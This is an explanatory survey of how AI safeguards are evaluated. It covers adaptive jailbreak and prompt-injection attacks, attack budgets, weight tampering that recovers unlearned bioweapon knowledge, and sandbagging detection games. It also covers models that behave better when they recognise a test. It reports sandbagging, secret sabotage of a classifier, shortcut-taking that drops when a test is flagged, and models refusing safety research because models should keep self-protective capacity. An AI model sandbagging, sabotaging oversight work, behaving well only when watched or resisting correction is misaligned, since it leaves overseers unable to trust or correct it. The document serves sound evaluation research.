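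Giving one attack a larger search budget does not replace trying a different attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their search program got past a guard model (a second AI model that screens requests and answers) only 3% of the time. A different attack, in which an AI model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time, even though it had a thirtieth of the search budget and was less successful overall. An evaluator who used only the attack with the highest average success rate would have missed most of this weakness.

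### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared in 2026

Adaptive tests have become more common since then, but their results are harder to interpret than those from 2025. He and colleagues ran fixed and adaptive attacks against seven defences, including several of the same 12, and recorded the highest success rate any attack reached against each defence. On one small model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another model the rise was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the rise may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, they ran those on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable. Running the fixed attacks again on the same 40 cases would show how much of the difference was due to adaptation.

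In the same study, no more than 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard, MELON or MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attacks had succeeded 71%, 76–95% and 96% of the time, respectively. The two teams used different target models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that "adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength, and readers can learn little from a report that a safeguard survived adaptive attacks unless it describes the attacker.

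*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent, a defence that checks every action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while an adaptive attack against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker who is free to adapt should do at least as well as one who isn't, since the adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attacks. The lower figure therefore suggests either chance or a weak adaptive attack. The adaptive test used a single hand-written attack on a weak model, and the researchers say the result is consistent with Progent's approach being harder to beat but does not establish it.

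The evidence is stronger for the defence that He and colleagues designed. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was between 2.9% and 3.8%, depending on the model. Adaptive attacks from the same study succeeded much more often against other defences, which served as positive controls, so weak attacks are an unlikely explanation for the pass. However, the designers also chose the attackers, and a team with no stake in the defence might find another attack that works.

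### What an informative pass looks like

The most instructive pass comes from the agent described in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), in which one part is backed by a proof and another only by measurement. The agent labels each input as coming from the operator, the user, a retrieved document or the web. An ordinary computer program outside the model selects the agent's task and permits or blocks its actions. The program uses only the labels, not the wording, so an instruction on a web page carries no authority, however persuasive. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations of labelled inputs up to a certain size, found none in which an untrusted source could change the task or authorise an action, and proved that the same holds for larger ones.

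The proof does not cover the text of the agent's answers, so the system protects that text by having the model strip commands out of untrusted material before using it. Protection raised the share of fixed injection attacks the model resisted from 27% to 94%.

Shkolnikov then had a different AI model attack the system adaptively. One version of the attacker could practise on a reconstructed copy of the defence. Another saw only the agent's answers and a grader's verdict on whether each attack had worked. A real outsider would not get that verdict. Each of these two versions tried 30 scenarios and succeeded in 13% of them, typically by making the agent write a haiku or a translation instead of the summary it was supposed to produce. A third version, which coordinated instructions across several sources, never succeeded. None of the attackers managed to authorise an action.

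The record on actions consists of only 12 attempts, all of which failed. That rules out only success rates above about 22%, which would be weak evidence on its own. The proof provides most of the evidence because it covers every possible wording, including those no tester has thought of. It can still fail if an assumption is false, for instance if the program contains a bug or an input gets the wrong label. Narisetty and colleagues point out that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text, which the system will then treat as the user's own words. Testers should therefore focus on the assumptions, since trying more wordings would only test what the proof already covers.

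The successes against the text also make the pass on actions more believable, because they show that the attackers worked and could influence the model. A broken tool is therefore unlikely to explain why they failed to authorise an action. To test whether they could have exploited a weak control on actions, an evaluator could run the same attackers against a copy of the agent with the outside program switched off. If they then triggered actions in most scenarios, their failure against the full system would be much stronger evidence that the program works.

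The drop from 94% to 87% may reflect adaptation, but chance could account for all of it because the margins of error overlap so much. They run from 88% to 97% for the first figure and from 70% to 95% for the second.

### How large the gap is in models people use

Commercial models can look almost perfectly safe until someone attacks them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports another FAR.AI test. The Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It complied with up to 99.4% of requests when the testers used a simple attack with the same short piece of text every time.

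DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model blocked every direct request, but three different attacks each succeeded at least 98% of the time. The attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was also the most successful. It was a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that had circulated on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged.

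Static attacks still have a place in testing, since the attack on Kimi used fixed text and the quickest attack on DeepSeek was an old one. A safeguard that fails against an old public attack is clearly weak, and running the test takes very little effort. Passing is only weak evidence that the safeguard works, because the next attack may be one the developer hasn't seen. It makes sense to start with known attacks and move on to adaptive ones only if the safeguard survives.

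Public tests differ in how far they go beyond that first stage. An early version of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark grades a system on ordinary harmful requests, then applies publicly known attacks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". This would expose a model like Kimi if the right attack were on the list. But the gap could be small even with a poor safeguard if the developer has studied the list.

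FAR.AI's leaderboard tries many more combinations, but it also uses only static attacks. None of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, so the test can detect safeguards as weak as theirs. The result is much weaker evidence about subtler weaknesses. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, that suggests fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations work, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but left them out because of the cost. FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that failing to find a universal jailbreak for these two models is not a certificate of safety.

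The grader can also hide successful attacks. In a check against human judgement, FAR.AI's automatic graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If they missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 61% and would not count as universal. Strong attacks can make this worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their AI grader sometimes refused to judge a response, mostly after the optimised attacks and mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

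Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, uses an adaptive system called Shade and measures how often it succeeds within a given number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Shade's results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, working as a coding agent. The last column shows the success rate expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first.

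| Attempts allowed | Attack success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

A report that gave only the first row would make the model look very safe, although a patient attacker succeeds more often than not. Multiplying up from the first row would also be misleading, because almost no targets would then be expected to survive 100 attempts, and 37% did. Some targets are evidently much harder than others. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as climbing towards certainty, which may be right, but three points aren't enough to show it.

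### Would an unlimited attacker break everything?

Someone whose safeguard fails such a test may object that the test was unfair, since no safeguard can withstand an attacker with unlimited time, money and inside knowledge. Xander Davies gives this objection some support in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, where he reports that his team, which tests safeguards with the leading developers, has jailbroken every frontier model it has examined. If every system fails, the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, and the evaluator can't learn from a failure which systems are safer.

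But Davies also reports that the attacks have become significantly harder to find. A test can show this only if it records how much effort the attack took, not just whether the safeguard eventually broke. The objection is therefore a good argument against yes-or-no verdicts but a poor one for using weaker attackers, because a weak attacker would fail against every safeguard and so also hide the differences between them.

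Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether the defences worked at all, rather than how much computing it took to break them. They consider a defence that falls to a cluster of computers within a day not to be secure in the cryptographic sense. That standard seems right for an attack that somebody can prepare once and use on thousands of victims, because a day of computing is then a trivial expense. It is less obviously right for an amateur who wants help with a weapon and may give up after an evening, because a defence that only delays attackers could still stop that person, even if an expert would get through.

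Some safeguards can pass a test that puts no limit on the attacker's effort, although only for the narrow claim they were built to satisfy. For example, no amount of rewording can get past Shkolnikov's control on actions if its assumptions are true.

### Setting the budget

For other safeguards, the testers' budget should be based on the threat in the developer's claim. Suppose a developer claims that an amateur with $1,000 and two weeks could not get reliable help with a chemical weapon. The testers need at least that much money and time, and the access that any customer has. They also need whatever the amateur could get from others, including public jailbreaks and AI models that help write new ones. If the claim is about a criminal group or a hostile state, the budget has to be larger. If no evaluator can match it, the developer should make a narrower claim.

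FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses results in these terms. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools and picking attacks at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two stronger models, FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Under the example claim, Grok and Gemini would clearly fail, at least if the jailbreaks covered chemistry. The other two would withstand $1,000 of random search, but the estimate does not show that they would withstand a person who learned from each refusal. The figures exclude the cost of building the tools, so a real amateur might have to spend more.

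One attacker's budget can be too low a standard for a test, because once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort, as happened with DeepSeek. If a company can detect and fix a leaked jailbreak within hours, the difficulty of finding a new one is still a meaningful barrier. But when a model's weights are public, nobody can fix the copies already downloaded, so the budget should reflect the combined effort of everyone who might publish an attack.

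The number of likely attackers matters even if they don't cooperate. If 50 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of success within the budget, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Claiming that a safeguard will stop all of them therefore requires very different evidence from claiming that it will stop one.

### Reporting effort and deciding when to stop

A useful report gives the share of attack campaigns that had succeeded after an hour, a day, a week and so on, up to the full budget. These times include preparing the attack as well as running it. If a tester had 40 hours but gave up after 3, the result is evidence about a 3-hour attack. Counting it as a failed 40-hour attack would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

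Claims about skilled people are expensive to test because an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If ten independent campaigns all fail, that rules out only success rates above about 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns, all failing. Few evaluators can afford 59 experts for a week each, so they will often have to combine a few human campaigns with many automated ones and report the two separately. Running some of the same attackers against an older safeguard with a known weakness would show whether they are competent, which matters more when there are few of them.

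When testers should stop depends on what they want to learn. If they are testing the claim that no attacker can get through within the budget, they can stop after one success that they can reproduce under realistic access, because it refutes the claim. To compare two safeguards or measure how much a new filter adds, they should continue through the planned campaigns and record when each one succeeds.

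Testers should use the full budget before recording a pass, even if their success rate stops rising earlier. A plateau may only mean that one method has stopped finding new attacks. The guard model that resisted a long search failed more often against a shorter search of a different kind. The plan should state in advance how testers will divide the budget between methods and when they will switch. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the result holds for that budget but gives no reason to expect the safeguard to withstand a larger one.

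## Altering the model to test what it can be made to do

Even a tester with a huge budget can try only a tiny share of the prompts a model might receive. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible 20-token messages than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that prompts could bring out, and it is an even poorer guide to what the model might do after an attacker modifies it. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Some companies also let customers train their closed models further, and thieves might steal the weights of the rest.

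Engineers deal with uncertain loads by testing a structure under stress at least as extreme as anything they expect in use. A building, for example, has to withstand several times its intended load. Che and colleagues propose the same for language models. In model tampering, the tester changes a model's weights or its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of only its inputs. The tester might train the model a little more, which is called fine-tuning, or delete some of its weights, or disturb its activations while it answers. (Testers can also alter activations to keep a model from recognising a test.)

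The analogy with buildings is imperfect, because a floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but a model that resists retraining may not resist every prompt. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether tampering is a harder test than prompting.

### Knowledge that prompts failed to find

Che and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that contained a good deal of knowledge about biology relevant to weapons. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only inputs and six that altered the model itself. They measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows results for the original model and five of the eight methods.

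| Unlearning method | Hazard score | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, had the best overall result before the attacks. It cut the hazard score from 0.70 to 0.26, almost the level of guessing, and the model could still converse nearly as well as before. The best input attack raised the score only to 0.28, so an evaluator who used only input attacks would have had good reason to report that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised the score to 0.66, reversing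 91% of the drop. Unless the attack itself taught the model the answers, most of the knowledge was still in the model after rerouting.

If passing had required a score below 0.40 after attack, all eight methods would have passed the input test and seven would have failed the tampering test. The original Llama would have failed the input test, but that test could not detect knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. The tampering took little effort, as none of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

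The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. Its score rose only to 0.36, but its conversation score had fallen from 7.8 to 1.2, and the model struggled to write fluent sentences. A model in that state is no help to someone building a weapon, or to anyone else, so its resistance to tampering is no great achievement. A pass on a tampering test means little until the evaluator has also checked the model's general ability. (Gradient difference did about as much damage, yet tampering still restored its score to 0.67, so the damage may not be the whole explanation for TAR's resistance.)

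A failed test also needs a check on general ability, because tampering can leave a model willing to answer anything but too incompetent to be dangerous. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They ran nine attacks on 21 small open models and tried 40 settings for each combination. Even within that limit, every model's harmful compliance rose above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack, including the five models with published defences built in. They also cite a review of the field which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, whereas independent red-teamers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

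### What tampering predicts about unseen prompts

Customers of a closed model usually can't tamper with it, but tampering is still useful to its developer if the results predict how the model would fare against prompts nobody has tried yet. Che and colleagues checked this on 65 models, which were eight training snapshots from each unlearning method plus one public model. The unlearning methods hadn't used any of the five input attacks, so these attacks could stand in for unforeseen ones. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

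The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, then provided an attack that most of the team could not see, as a stricter check. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, and the attack did better on the other five. Fine-tuning is therefore a cautious estimate of what a new prompt can do, but not a strict upper bound.

Gentler kinds of tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work best on the same models as the input attacks did, so they gave some idea of which models were most vulnerable. Che and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

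The 65 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all descend from one small Llama model and 64 are snapshots of just eight training runs. In a separate jailbreak experiment with nine models, fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but there were too few models to establish a reliable correlation. It is not yet known whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

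For a closed model, passing a tampering test is stronger evidence than failing one. If hostile fine-tuning can't bring out a capability, a clever prompt probably can't either, but a capability that fine-tuning does bring out may still be beyond the reach of any prompt. Since tampering defeated seven of the eight unlearning methods, and the eighth had already broken the model it was applied to, the evaluator should also record how much tampering was needed, just as they would record the effort behind a jailbreak.

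### Models that do badly on purpose

A test of dangerous capabilities can go wrong even without an attacker if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal, but a sandbagging model's score looks the same as a weak model's.

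Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether testers could tell which models were sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular signal. The signal gave away no answers, so a higher score with it showed that the model had been holding back. This made the two models good positive controls. A second team had 160 working hours to find them without training any of the models.

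The testers classified one model in five correctly. Their worst mistake involved two models, Cedar and Yew. Cedar was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate one with 8 billion. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger. The testers put the probability of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar and 95% for Yew, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

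Reading transcripts did not help, because Cedar's mistakes looked just like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. An AI agent that read transcripts for the testers treated the 49.9% that Baobab, an honest model, scored on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Trying different prompts, including Bible verses, did not help either, because some of these prompts raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' scores.

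Probes, simple detectors trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity, gave consistently high readings on Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, a habit the first team had planted to confuse them, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights. The same technique had roughly doubled the scores of models that were merely told to sandbag. On tasks where Cedar or Oak (the other sandbagger) was holding back, it raised scores by an average of 9%, compared with 4% on tasks where they performed well.

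*Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and another AI model, after reading the reasoning, concludes that the mistake was deliberate. That can work when a model writes down its intentions, but Cedar could underperform without doing so because its training had made underperformance a habit.

### What training recovered

The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. For each task, they fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This always raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked, and the testers changed their verdict on it. Their verdicts were now right for two of the five models.

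The testers could have caught Oak as well. Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and they ran out of time before training it on one. They had suspected Oak in the first round but wrongly cleared it when training on other tasks did not improve its hacking. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training a model not to refuse harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered none of either sandbagger's hidden performance.

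Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the testers still believed it was sandbagging. A small reference model they knew was honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Training was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers use it for removal.

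These false positives are less of a problem than they seem for a developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be. Baobab's extra 10 points may well be real ability that the original prompt failed to bring out, and a determined user could bring it out too. The false positives matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether the model is deceptive, because sandbagging is a serious accusation.

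The method was tested on only two sandbaggers, so its true success rate could be as low as about 22%. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for its own reasons, which might perform well whenever it detected that it was in training and sandbag elsewhere. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which introduced these models, had already found that a few good demonstrations often fully recover the hidden abilities. It warned that this approach may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

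### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it never had. This happened with one task in the sandbagging game, winning or drawing at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. One demonstration was enough for most models to score nearly 100%, because they could repeat the demonstrated moves. If a test's fine-tuning would teach any model a dangerous skill, safe models will fail as often as unsafe ones, and the pass factor will be 1.

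The type of training does not establish whether a model has gained a new ability or is showing one it already had. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), imitating good demonstrations can give a model new abilities, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, may only strengthen behaviour the model could already produce.

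In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a control to tell whether retraining recovers suppressed facts or teaches them again. They used facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After an unlearning method had suppressed all of these facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test, so any it got right must have survived the unlearning.

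The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, when tested on knowledge from the original training. Because the original model was retrained too, practice with the question format doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that the methods hide knowledge more than they remove it, and it supports the same reading of Che and colleagues' results, which covered some of the same methods.

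The control works for isolated facts but much less well for skills, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. Deeb and Roger dropped skill-based questions from one of their data sets for this reason. For skills, an evaluator can instead train on one subject and test on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Since a science question can't teach hacking, this shows that Cedar already had the ability. It doesn't show that Cedar was hiding it, because the honest reference model also improved at reasoning after training on a programming example.

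Evaluators can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and see how much of the gain appears there too. With a password-locked model, they can compare the gain from training with the gain from entering the password. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so most of the gain from training may have been new skill, unless the password failed to unlock everything.

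Learning speed is a weaker clue to whether a model already has the knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model stopped gaining facts it already half knew after about 10 passes through the training data, but was still gaining unfamiliar ones up to the twentieth. However, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy improves with more data in both cases, so a learning curve does not clearly distinguish the two. Some defences also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which would make hidden knowledge look like missing knowledge.

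How much this matters depends on the claim. If a developer says that a closed model lacks some knowledge, a test that teaches the model that knowledge is unfair. If the developer is about to publish the weights, attackers will be able to teach the model whatever they like, so the test should compare how far they would get with this model and with the ones they already have.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

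Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could make it do by altering it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

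One biology test asked open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored higher than the experts.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach High in either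 field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The biology result is more informative than the hacking result, because the large rise on the threat questions shows that the training could bring out what refusals had hidden. In hacking, the model had never refused, and the gains were within the margin of error. That could mean that the model had no hidden ability or that the training was not good enough to bring it out. Wallace and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The hardest hacking tests don't help to decide between the two explanations, since every model scored zero on them without hints.

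Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tested the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared gpt-oss with rival open models that had not been through the same hostile training. This comparison errs on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. Even so, gpt-oss had only a small advantage over them in biology. But a comparison with rivals can justify one release after another, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, and Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider the absolute risk.

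Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. By late 2026, some written guidance did call for such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists capability tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Under the framework, a developer should release the weights without restrictions only if the risk is broadly acceptable for maliciously altered versions as well as the original. The tests should match what the strongest likely attacker could do, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

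Developers have also begun to release models in stages, which leaves time to act on a bad result. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains the approach behind the company's open-weight Inkling models, recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Developers who stage a release still need the hostile training, because partners who only send prompts to a model could miss capabilities hidden by its refusals.

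A model that never learned the dangerous material should be able to pass such a test. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, and report that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards. But when OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data for gpt-oss, it saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research on models trained on biological data, in which harmful knowledge sometimes survived filtering and common techniques could recover it. A developer who relies on filtering therefore still needs to put the finished model through the worst-case training.

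## Making the test hard to recognise as a test

Hostile training shows what an attacker could get out of a model. To learn how the model behaves when nobody has tampered with it, an evaluator has to put it in a situation and watch. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, can make that observation worthless, because a dangerous model that recognises the test may pass by behaving well until it is over.

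### How recognition changes a result

A single sentence identifying a task as a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took the shortcut about as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%). If a test consisted of ten such runs and a model passed only if it never took the shortcut, Fable 5.2 would pass 48% of the time with the line and 2% without it.

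This result comes from one scenario and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. But another observation supports it. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's planted temptations, yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise planted temptations as tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether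 the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often voiced wrong guesses about the objective. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would normally heed, and the evaluator would record a false alarm. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low just from knowing that the model suspects a test.

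Models can also recognise tests of ability. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Raising the stakes or giving the model a stronger motive to misbehave makes a propensity test tougher, but it can also make the test easier to recognise. Real users seldom ask a model to work on its own replacement, for example, so such a request is a clue that the model is being tested. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes asking models to write a classifier for a purpose they would dislike, to see whether they would secretly sabotage it. Opus 4.6 never did, while the older Opus 4.1 did in 0.8% of cases. Anthropic calls the scenario "somewhat leading and contrived" and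 warns that awareness of being tested may affect the results. Opus 4.6 may have done better because it is more trustworthy than Opus 4.1, or only because it is better at recognising a test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

The most detailed public attempt to make a high-stakes test look real came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research by doing it badly.

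The team built on Petri, in which a second AI model plays the user and makes up the output of every tool. Without detailed guidance, this second model tends to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. The team therefore studied the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools, its instructions and the way it manages a conversation. Each scenario combined four choices:

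- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics
- the method, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

A model can recognise a test by its task or by its environment, for example when a tool returns implausible output. To separate these, the researchers took logs of their colleagues' everyday work with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. Because the tasks matched those in the real sessions, a model could recognise the simulation only by its environment.

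They measured awareness in two ways. For the prompted measure, they either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation, or waited until the end of a session and questioned it about being tested. For the unprompted measure, they searched the model's answers and reasoning for mentions of a test.

On everyday tasks, most of the models did worse than chance at picking the simulation out of a pair, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The prompted tests did not include GPT-5. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like than the original Petri 74% of the time. But even in a realistic environment, all the models could still tell these scenarios from real work, and their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

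Without prompting, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team could not read GPT-5's reasoning, and GPT-5 wrote little other text while using tools. These counts include passing and hypothetical remarks, after which a model often carried on as if the situation were real. Petri can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, so counting only the final version of each conversation would understate awareness. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness in the final version, awareness in any version and the average across all versions.

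They found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but people who reviewed some of these found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, for example on the grounds that models should keep some capacity to protect themselves. The simulator's instructions to look for misalignment contributed to these refusals, because they sometimes led it to distort harmless tasks. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to do pupils' homework for them.

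Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of getting away with it, or in response to a trigger nobody tried. They tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. They add that recognising the task as a test may be unavoidable, and that this matters less if the same task would also look like a test in real use. That is a fair point, but confirming that it would look like one requires comparing the scenarios with real sessions of equally sensitive work, and the models judged AISI's everyday logs much less sensitive than the scenarios.

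The study also lacked a positive control. Without confirmed examples of sabotage, the team found it hard to tune the grader, and nobody knows how often the whole procedure would catch a saboteur. Using the same scenarios to test models like the three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained would give at least a rough detection rate.

### What models notice and what they write

Counting a model's remarks about tests is easy, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't state. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites AISI figures from the Opus 4.6 system card. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who looked only at disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

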